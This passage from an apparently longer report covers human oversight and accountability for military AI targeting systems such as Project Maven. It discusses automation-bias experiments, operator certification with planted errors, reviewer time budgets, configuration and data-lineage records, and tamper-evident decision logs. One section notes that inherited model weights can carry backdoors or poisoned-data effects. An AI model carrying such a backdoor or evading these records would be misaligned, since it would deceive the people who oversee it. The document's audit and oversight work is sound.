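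The Pentagon has also been slow to define its AI jobs. GAO found in December 2023 that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce and still had to develop a qualification programme for it. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. The qualification programme appears to be meant mainly for AI specialists, so even when finished it might not cover an artillery officer who uses Maven.

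### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, such as a bus labelled as a military truck. It also causes errors of omission, in which the operator overlooks something because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

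Operators can move from distrusting a system to relying on it too much. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target (GZERO Media, 2026).

*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Manson's account of early distrust of Maven. Analysts in Somalia received a version that judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked far too many objects. The analysts reasonably distrusted it and soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood their work to sit among them, persuade them to try again and help adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon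 on the person's shoulder. The software later detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and whom they would have missed if they had kept ignoring it.

Operators can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake in 2003 by trusting their system too much. Training operators only to be more sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the Vincennes.

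### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from their visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change it. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

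People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated probability of doing so peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task were less likely to change their answers. Participants with perfect practice scores did so 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

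Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since about half the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

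| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

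The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, roughly 524. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answers. If so, the 44.4% figure greatly overstates cadets' distrust.

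Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An official who calls a system "extensively tested" after a hurried trial could therefore persuade careful officers to rely on it too much.

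The results are consistent with military education reducing automation bias, but they don't prove it, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited. Most were men, unlike the comparison group. That group had also taken the survey earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

### What these experiments cannot show about combat

Participants in both studies committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but Maven's users often see the machine's answer first. In the demonstrations that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes, possible targets appear on screen already inside a yellow box. An operator who sees the box first may look for reasons to agree with it.

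The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and a system that poor would probably never be fielded. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Ten rounds can't show how attention fades over weeks in which nearly every recommendation is right.

Neither study tested errors of omission. Participants had no commander waiting for an answer, were not at the end of a long shift, and had no lives at stake. Experienced targeters might do better than cadets because they know the work, or worse because they are tired and under orders to hurry. The 3.9% figure is useful for comparing two groups on one task, but it can't serve as an estimate for a targeting team, so a unit has to measure its own operators on its own system.

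### A training and certification procedure

The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate users' instructions as well as their reactions, but its AI test manual doesn't set a pass mark for individual operators. A political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries by October 2024, urges states to train the people who "use or approve the use of" these systems. That wording includes commanders as well as the analysts at the screen. The declaration doesn't specify an examination either, so a programme has to write its own.

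Training should begin with the system's known limits, in terms operators can act on. "Misses four in ten trucks under camouflage nets" is more useful than "reduced performance against concealed targets". Operators should also learn how much evidence supports each claim, for example "no failures in 60 daylight trials" rather than "extensively tested".

Next, operators should practise the task without the machine, because they can't check a label if they can't identify a truck themselves. Then they should work through the errors the machine made during model testing. In the earlier example of the missile-launcher detector, testers found 310 false alarms and ten misses. Instructors can use some of these errors for practice and keep the rest for the examination. They should include the misses, so that operators learn to search images where the software marked nothing.

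A short general lecture on AI is a poor substitute for training with the system itself. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with some background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that a short course would make anyone more trusting, but it gives little reason to expect that one would correct overreliance.

To certify an operator, examiners plant known errors among correct recommendations and count how many the operator catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. If an operator catches all of 29 varied planted errors, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the operator catches more than 90% of errors of that kind. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the examination needs 290 cases, which take about 23 hours, or three shifts, at 4.8 minutes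 each.

Examiners could finish testing in under five hours by planting errors in half the cases, but operators would soon expect errors and check the recommendations more carefully than they would in service. Examiners also have to count the correct recommendations that operators reject, since an operator who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error.

Operators need a refresher after each update. A new version may have stopped confusing buses with trucks but started missing trucks in shadow, and operators who learned the old weaknesses will watch for the wrong errors. Instructors can take new practice cases from the regression tests. If the update changes the kinds of error the system makes, operators should also repeat part of the examination before using the new version.

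Finally, operators need written authority to refuse a recommendation. A refusal should stand unless a named senior officer reviews the evidence and takes responsibility for overturning it. Refusals also shouldn't count against a unit's output. Former US official Steven Feldstein says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An operator whose unit is judged by the number of targets it generates is penalized for every refusal.

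The rules can be looser when a false alarm does little harm. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a commander who credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot can respond to such a warning by turning away from a missile that may not exist, but targeting needs stricter rules because a strike can't be undone.

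### How much time reviewers have

Even certified operators need enough time to review each recommendation. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. As an illustration, 50 reviewers each working an eight-hour shift have 24,000 minutes a day between them. They could spend 24 minutes on each recommendation if they received 1,000 a day, but only 4.8 minutes if they received 5,000.

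Those figures describe Maven's capacity, but its actual output in the 2026 Iran campaign is less clear. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The number of targets struck can differ from the number Maven proposed, because a commander can refuse a proposed target or strike one that Maven didn't propose. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Manson cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, a figure that Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role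 in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days. None of these accounts gives the number of proposed targets that people refused.

| Daily volume | Minutes for each, one reviewer | Minutes for each, two reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 to 500 (strikes after three weeks) | 48 to 80 | 24 to 40 |
| 1,000 (capacity before language models) | 24 | 12 |
| 5,000 (capacity with language models) | 4.8 | 2.4 |

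The table leaves out time for breaks, briefings and shift handovers. If these take a quarter of the day, the 4.8 minutes for each recommendation becomes 3.6. Smaller teams would have even less time. CSIS describes exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If all 20 did nothing but review, they would have less than two minutes for each of 5,000 recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry also mention an official goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give 50 people on duty three minutes for each.

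Some targets can be reviewed before the day of the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places that forces must not strike. Lawyers and planners then work from the database, so reviewers may have examined many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. The time budget therefore applies best to targets that appear during a campaign. A target approved long ago also needs a fresh check, since outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab.

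Maven's supporters can fairly argue that it makes each minute of an analyst's time more productive. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His percentages are a rough estimate from someone invested in the project, but gathering data clearly took a lot of time. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. That conclusion is unproven, because CSIS gives no figures for how many errors reviewers catch at the higher speed.

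### How to tell whether approval is a real check

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators refuse, but it proves nothing by itself. In the example below, three units each review 1,000 recommendations and refuse 20.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
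| Unit B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Unit C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Units A, B and C all have an override rate of 2%. Unit A's operators reject every wrong recommendation and accept every correct one, Unit B's miss nine errors in ten, and Unit C's reject only correct recommendations. A low override rate may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A high rate does not prove that operators are checking well, because they may be rejecting correct recommendations.

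Supervisors can use the time spent on each decision to identify approvals that were too fast to include the required checks. If opening the latest image and checking the no-strike list takes two minutes, a ten-second approval can't have included both. A long review is less conclusive, because the operator may have left the screen open and walked away. Supervisors should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. They should also compare the start of a shift with its end, and quiet days with busy ones.

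The best-known claim about rushed review is about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person and that officers put the error rate at 10%. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account, and Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Reliable records of review times could settle much of this dispute.

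The errors reviewers catch are the most direct evidence that they are checking the system's recommendations. A unit can continue the certification test in service by planting five errors a week among the recommendations each of its 50 reviewers sees, or 250 in all. If the unit handles 1,000 recommendations a day, this would take less than 4% of the reviewers' time. A planted target must never reach a weapon, so the software has to remove it as soon as the reviewer responds. If the unit can't guarantee that, it should run the test on a separate training copy, although reviewers who know they are being tested may take more care.

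Planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake that examiners thought to include. The unit should also have independent analysts recheck a random sample of real decisions, both approvals and refusals, without a time limit and without seeing the first reviewer's answer. These checks can also show how fast reviewers can work before they miss too many errors. If reviewers catch 95% of errors when they spend 24 minutes on each recommendation but only 50% when they spend 4.8 minutes, the commander needs either more reviewers or a limit on how many recommendations the system may send them.

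## Recording data, model and configuration

When a recheck finds a wrong recommendation, investigators need to know exactly what was running when the system produced it. A product name and version number are seldom enough, because two workstations may both run "truck detector 3.2" while one has a lower threshold, an older map, or a model that engineers compressed to fit a smaller computer.

### What the baseline must identify

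The configuration baseline has to identify every component and setting that could change the output.

| Component | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | The exact file in use, with a stored copy | Retraining on the same data can produce a different model |
| Code | Versions of the application and of every library it uses | A library update can change how the software resizes an image before the model receives it |
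| Training and tuning data | The exact datasets, including any used to adapt a bought-in model | A type of vehicle missing from the data may explain an error |
| Thresholds and other settings | Each value, who changed it and when | A lower threshold produces more alerts from the same model |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions a language model receives with each request | One changed sentence can affect every answer |
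| Tool permissions | What an agent may search, edit or send | Investigators can rule out actions the agent had no permission to take |
| Retrieved databases | The edition of each map, target list or document collection the system consults | A good model can repeat an outdated entry |
| Sensor firmware | The version of the software built into each camera or radar | An update that sharpens the picture changes the model's input |
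| Hardware | The type of processor and its driver version | Rounding differences can push a score across the threshold |
| Compression | The method, and the compressed file itself | The smaller model may make errors that the original doesn't |

The record should include the hardware, even though it is the easiest item to dismiss, because it can change whether the system produces an alert. Different processors may add long sums in a different order, which leads to tiny rounding differences. These rarely matter, but if the alert threshold is 0.65 and the same input scores 0.651 on one machine and 0.649 on another, only the first machine produces an alert.

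Compression can have larger effects. Engineers may store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some precision. The compressed model is a separate file with its own errors, so the baseline has to identify both versions. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a template for a model that predicts cancer risk, with fields for numerical precision, compression and graphics processor. A military programme could copy those fields.

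If the developers started from another organisation's model, the baseline should name that model too. Lugo and Davis (2026) warn in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that the weights of such a model can bring backdoors or the effects of poisoned data into a fielded system.

The programme must also record which baseline each machine is running, because an update may reach some units days before others. Simulators need configuration records too, and the Department of Defense requires test organisations to document the hardware and software configuration of the simulations they use to test AI.

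### Version numbers, hashes and signatures

A version number is a readable label that helps people discuss a release, but because someone chose it, it doesn't prove anything about the file. A developer might correct a small fault and forget to change the number, leaving two different files with the same label.

A cryptographic hash can tell two files apart. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing any part of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. For a dataset of a million images, the team can hash each image, list the results and then hash the list. The final hash covers the whole dataset, and the list identifies any image that has changed.

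If investigators hash the model on a workstation and get the recorded value, they know it is the file that the developers released. They still don't know whether the model was any good, or whether the software was using that file at the time of the strike. To record which file is in use, the software can calculate the hash whenever it loads the model and save the result. If the programme keeps the hash but loses the model, investigators can't recreate the model or run it. They can only use the hash to check a copy if someone finds one.

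Someone who can replace a model may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. To guard against this, the release team lists every file's hash in a manifest and digitally signs the manifest with a private key. Before installation, the unit's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and rejects the release if either check fails.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) says a signature assures that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A false statement can still carry a valid signature, and so can a file signed by a thief with a stolen key. An ordinary signature also doesn't prove when someone signed, which matters if investigators suspect that someone wrote a record after the strike. An independent timestamping service can supply that proof, as can a copy filed with another office on the same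 day.

Signing is already a step in the Pentagon's model software process, according to the Department of Defense's software testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024). Test agencies can also put the hash of the tested model in their signed report. A reviewer can then compare it with the hash of the fielded model to check whether the test results apply to the same file.

### Data lineage

A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show where it came from. For the truck detector, a data lineage record would name the flight and camera that produced each video and the program that cut the video into frames. It would also record who labelled the frames, what instructions they followed, which images someone removed and why, and how the team divided the rest into datasets. For every step, the team would record the hash of the input, the version of the program, and the hash of the output. The output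 of one step is the input to the next, so if someone alters the data in between, the first step's output hash won't match the second step's input hash.

If investigators learn that a contractor spent two weeks labelling buses with roof racks as trucks, a lineage record lets them find the affected images, every dataset that includes them, and every model trained on those datasets. Without the record, they would know that the detector confuses buses with trucks but might never find out why, or which other models had the same fault.

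A complete lineage record can't replace the stored weights, because training is partly random. The record is also complete only if people enter every step. Developers often track lineage with tools such as DVC and MLflow, but *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that they don't enforce verifiable trust across the whole development process. A developer could train a model on an extra dataset without recording it.

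*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Ghent University that reduces this risk by doing the training itself. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record. In evaluations, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added negligible overhead.

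The platform gives developers much less freedom, since it accepts only a few standard kinds of task and works only with the TensorFlow software framework. It is a proof of concept and covers only training, so it would not record a threshold that a unit changed after training. It can prove that the developers used a particular dataset but can't check whether the labels are correct, so the proof would hold even if a fifth of the vehicles labeled as trucks were buses.

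### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Organisations use it mainly to check whether they are running a component with a newly discovered security flaw, and under the Pentagon's software test manual, developers monitor one for that purpose. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, sets out the basic contents of these lists for all software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

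An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. The G7 group published a list of minimum contents in May 2026. The list has seven groups of entries, covering the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for a model include its producer, version, hash, latest update and any earlier model it came from. Those for a dataset include its sources, collection and labelling methods, and sensitivity.

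The list is voluntary, and its purpose is cybersecurity rather than accident investigation. It has no dedicated entries for detection thresholds, system prompts, tool permissions or the date of a dataset. The group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it. A military programme can use the list as a starting point and add what is missing. It should also keep every old edition of the document, because the system and model entries include the date of only the latest update.

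A bill of materials can link to the model card, but Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that developers write model cards by hand and that nobody can guarantee they are complete or accurate. They also say that few organisations use bills of materials, partly because the tools are immature and people have to update the documents by hand. Updating them by hand is especially hard for a military unit that changes its settings between releases.

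### Three changes in one week

Suppose a unit uses the truck detector on drone video. The developers install version 3.2 on Monday. Analysts complain about missed trucks, so on Wednesday an officer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65. On Friday the unit receives a new map layer, which marks a former military depot as a bus station. The software warns operators whenever a detection falls on a civilian site.

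| Baseline | In force from (UTC) | Detector | Threshold | Map layer |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 41 | The previous month | 3.1 | 0.80 | March |
| 42 | Monday 06:00 | 3.2 | 0.80 | March |
| 43 | Wednesday 14:20 | 3.2 | 0.65 | March |
| 44 | Friday 09:00 | 3.2 | 0.65 | April |

On Thursday, the detector labels a bus at the old depot as a military truck, with a score of 0.71, and a strike destroys the bus. Baseline 43 is in force at the time. Its full entry might read as follows.

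- Detector: version 3.2, compressed to 8 bits, hash beginning 9c41. Original file, hash beginning e07b. Copies of both in the programme archive.
- Application: version 5.0.4, with a list of its libraries and a signed manifest.
- Training data: dataset 18, hash beginning 52da, with its lineage record. No further tuning.
- Threshold: 0.65, lowered from 0.80 by the operations officer on Wednesday at 14:20 UTC because of missed trucks. Tested only at 0.80.
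- Map layer: March edition, hash beginning b316, with the date of the last check on each site.
- Equipment: camera firmware 2.7, workstation type C, graphics driver 551.
- System prompt and tool permissions: none, because the system has no language model.

The last entry is useful because a blank would leave investigators unsure whether someone had forgotten to fill it in. With this record and the stored files, they can rebuild Thursday's system and rerun the video. They should get the same truck label, with no warning about a civilian site. If an entry is missing, they will probably substitute whatever they have available.

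| Missing entry | Likely substitute | Result of the rerun | Likely wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector version | Version 3.1 from an old archive | A score of 0.58 and no alert | The analyst acted without an alert |
| Threshold | The tested value, 0.80 | No alert | The workstation malfunctioned |
| Map layer | The April edition now in use | An alert with a civilian-site warning | The analyst ignored a warning |

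Two of these mistakes would result in the analyst being unfairly blamed. The threshold entry also shows that the unit was using a setting nobody had tested, which a rerun can't show.

Three changes allow eight combinations of old and new components, but only four were in use. Investigators need accurate times to tell which one applied when a strike took place. If the unit's clocks are three hours ahead of UTC, a strike on Wednesday at 16:00 local time took place at 13:00 UTC, before the threshold changed at 14:20 UTC. Someone who compared 16:00 with 14:20 without checking the time zones would choose the wrong baseline.

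An officer can change a threshold in a few seconds and is unlikely to fill in a form afterwards. The software should therefore record the old value, new value, time and user automatically, and prompt the officer only for a reason.

### Target databases and other reference data

The map layer is reference data, which the system consults during operations but was not trained on. An outdated entry can cause a fatal error even if the model works perfectly.

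Reports on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 describe this kind of failure. The US had classified the site as a naval facility, but it had become an elementary school. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and flagged them in an intelligence tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the school was nevertheless on lists of verified targets.

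The databases also contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

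These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings as of early July 2026. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame analysts for missing both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. If the sources are right, a complete record of Maven's model and settings would not have revealed the main cause.

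Each entry in a target database should record its source, the date of the observation, the date it was added, who last verified it and how, when the next check is due, and any unresolved objection. A single "last updated" date can mislead, because correcting the spelling of a site's name would make the entry look new even if it rests on a ten-year-old photograph.

Investigators can also reach different conclusions about blame depending on whether they see the date of an observation or the date it was entered. Suppose a depot closes in March, a strike hits it in May, and an analyst records the closure in June. If the database keeps only the March date, investigators may think commanders had the information in May. The database therefore has to store both dates and keep the old entry when a correction is added.

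Investigators also need to know which copy of the data each headquarters had. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators did not yet understand how the outdated Minab data had reached Central Command, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information. Both headquarters could answer such questions if they kept dated copies of what they sent and received, with matching hashes.

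A programme can flag stale entries by setting an age limit for each type of target. A bridge might need a check every year, a building near homes every 30 days, and a mobile missile launcher every few hours. Shorter limits require more staff. If a database holds 5,000 fixed targets and each check takes half an hour, a 90-day limit means about 56 checks a day, enough work for three or four analysts. A 30-day limit would need ten or eleven.

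The Minab reports suggest that a warning isn't enough when commanders are in a hurry. If most entries carry one, staff will get used to clicking past it. The software could instead keep a stale entry off the strike list until someone rechecks it or a named commander overrides the block and gives a reason. This would slow the opening of a campaign, so commanders might accept older data for an isolated radar but not for a building in a town.

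### Models on a vendor's servers

A headquarters that uses a language model on a vendor's servers can't hash the weights, because it never receives them. If the model's name refers to whichever version is newest, the vendor can replace the model without the headquarters doing anything. The vendor may also change its safety filters, its hidden instructions or the way it compresses the model without changing the version name.

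Vendors often withhold their training data too, so the lineage record may end at the vendor's name. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises anyone without access to a model file to mark its hash as unknown. The vendor could supply the hash without revealing the weights, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file. Investigators who later gained access to the stored model could use the hash to check that it was the right one.

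Old versions also disappear, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did during Google's consistency study. A dispute can make a model unavailable too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, made by the software company Palantir, when the Iran campaign began. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* describes Anthropic as Palantir's former AI partner. Pirate Wires also reports a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over an update that crippled AI systems at the CDC, the US public health agency, and heightened the administration's fears about who controls the technology. Anyone who wants to rerun a request from February may need a model that Maven no longer uses.

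The easiest remedy is a pinned version, meaning that the headquarters requests one exact version and the vendor agrees not to change it without notice. The headquarters then goes without improvements and security fixes until it has tested the next version, and the vendor will still retire the old one eventually. Pinning also conflicts with pressure to field new models within 30 days of release.

The headquarters can look for unannounced changes by sending the same 100 requests every day. If an update alters 2% of replies, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 will change. The headquarters first has to measure how much the replies vary when nothing has been updated.

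Escrow gives investigators more certainty. An independent organisation stores the weights and the software needed to run them, and releases them under agreed conditions, such as an inquiry into civilian deaths. Storage is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes and fits on one drive. Protecting the weights from theft costs much more, and some vendors may refuse to hand over one of their most valuable assets. Investigators would also need enough specialised chips to run the model, and someone should run it once at the start to confirm that nothing is missing.

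With retained test access, the vendor keeps the old version and lets investigators query it for an agreed period, perhaps five years. Vendors may accept this more readily than escrow because the weights never leave the company, but the government would probably have to pay for the reserved hardware. Investigators would also depend on a company that might itself be under investigation, have closed, or have fallen out with the government.

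A programme can avoid some of these problems by running the model on government servers, where the vendor can't update it unnoticed. It could also choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, hash and store. Either choice requires hardware and staff, and the programme may have to accept a less capable model. The developers may still keep the training data secret.

### What to save first

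A team with one day before release should copy everything it can and write the descriptions later. It can calculate a hash or write a model card next month if it still has the files, but it can't recover a threshold that nobody recorded before changing it.

| Record | Time needed | What happens if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights, code and settings | Hours | An update may overwrite the only copy |
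| Copies of the maps, target entries and other reference data | Hours | Later edits may hide what the unit knew |
| Name, version, prompt and settings of a vendor's model, with replies to a fixed set of requests | Hours | The vendor may change or retire the model |
| List of hardware and firmware on each machine | Hours | Technicians may replace or update the equipment |
| Automatic recording of changes to settings | A day if the software supports it, otherwise longer | Nobody can reliably recover earlier values |
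| Sources of the training data and instructions to labellers | A day for rough notes, weeks for full lineage | Staff leave and contractors delete files |
| AI bill of materials and finished model card | Days or weeks | The team can still write them from the saved files |

The copies should be stored where neither the developers nor the unit can alter them. If the reference data take up 50 gigabytes, full daily copies add about 18 terabytes a year. The programme can reduce this by saving one full copy and then only the changes. A forward unit with a poor connection can store its copies locally and send their hashes to headquarters, which takes almost no bandwidth and makes later tampering detectable.

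Before release, someone who didn't build the system should install it on a spare machine using only the saved files and notes. They can then run ten test images and compare the scores with those from the original machine. If the scores differ or the software won't start, something is missing from the record, and the developers are still available to supply it.

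## Recording decisions during operations

Investigators need a decision log, a time-stamped record of what the system received and produced, what the operator saw, and what the operator did. With only a complete configuration record, they could rebuild the detector that labelled a bus as a military truck, but they wouldn't know what the analyst saw on the screen, how long the analyst looked at it, or what else the analyst checked before approving the label.

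The USS Vincennes case shows how much can depend on one detail in such a log. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the ship's computer had changed an approaching airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the airliner using the old number, the crew replied that track 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was climbing, and all 290 people aboard died when the ship shot it down.

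Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving. The Navy's investigation contradicted him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A Pentagon official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* that the ship's computer records showed the aircraft climbing. Without those records, investigators would have relied much more on the memories of a crew that had believed it was under attack.

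### One recommendation, field by field

A log entry for the bus might look like this, with all times in UTC.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation number | R-20417, unchanged from first alert to strike order | Do all these records concern the same target? |
| Time | Frame captured 11:42:03, alert shown 11:42:05 | In what order did events happen? |
| Configuration | Baseline 43 | What was running? |
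| Inputs | Ten seconds of video from drone 6, its position, the March map entry for the site | What information did the system have? |
| Output | One vehicle, "military truck", score 0.71 | What did the model produce, and how confidently? |
| Alternatives | "Bus", score 0.22, not shown to the analyst | Could the reviewer have chosen another answer? |
| Display | Red box, "TRUCK, HIGH CONFIDENCE", no score, no site warning | What did the reviewer see? |
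| Review | Analyst 14, alert open for 45 seconds, seven other alerts waiting | Who checked it, and was there enough time? |
| Other evidence | Opened one earlier frame, did not open the no-strike list | What else did the reviewer consult? |
| Decision | Analyst approved the label at 11:42:50; duty commander approved a strike on these coordinates at 11:58:12 | Who decided what? |
| Result | Strike at 12:06; images the next day showed a bus | Was the recommendation right? |

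The log needs a separate field for what the screen showed, because that can differ from the model's output. This screen labeled every alert "high confidence", so when the officer lowered the threshold on Wednesday, weaker detections got the same label. The analyst also couldn't see that the model had given "bus" a score. An investigator with only the model's output might conclude that the analyst had ignored a middling score. The simplest remedy is to save an image of the screen. Saving a list of the displayed items takes less space, but then someone has to be able to run the old interface to reconstruct the screen.

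The software can record how long an alert was open and which files the analyst opened, but it can't record a phone call or a glance at a colleague's screen. The analyst can add those in an optional short note.

An approval has to identify exactly what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an AI agent that sends a document to an outside address. The agent's own interface logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no confirmation for that recipient and attachment. The logged confirmation shows little more than that someone clicked a button. A strike approval should name the target, the coordinates and an expiry time, and a system other than the one that made the recommendation should record it. Then, if the coordinates change, investigators can see that the approval no longer applies. Zhao adds that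 even a perfect record of an approval can't show what the approver understood.

The log must include recommendations that operators rejected and alerts that nobody opened, or the unit can't calculate its override rate. The outcome of a decision may not be known for days, so it should go in a new entry linked to the original, which stays unchanged. If the detector misses a truck, it makes no recommendation and the log has no entry, so investigators can find the error only in the full video.

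### Clocks

Investigators often have to combine records from a drone, a server and a workstation, each with its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers 24 metres in 1.7 seconds, so an investigator matching a log entry to separately stored video could identify the wrong vehicle.

Machines can correct their clocks over a network or from GPS, but an enemy can jam GPS, and a forward unit may lose its network for days. Each machine should therefore number its entries in sequence and, whenever it regains contact, record how far its clock had drifted. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard in which operational entries carry both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case they differ.

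### Tamper-evident storage

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let users change or delete old ones. An administrator may be able to bypass this restriction, so the log also needs chained hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, gives a typical design. Each entry holds a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash, calculated from those two items and the entry's contents. If someone alters entry 200, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 201. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry.

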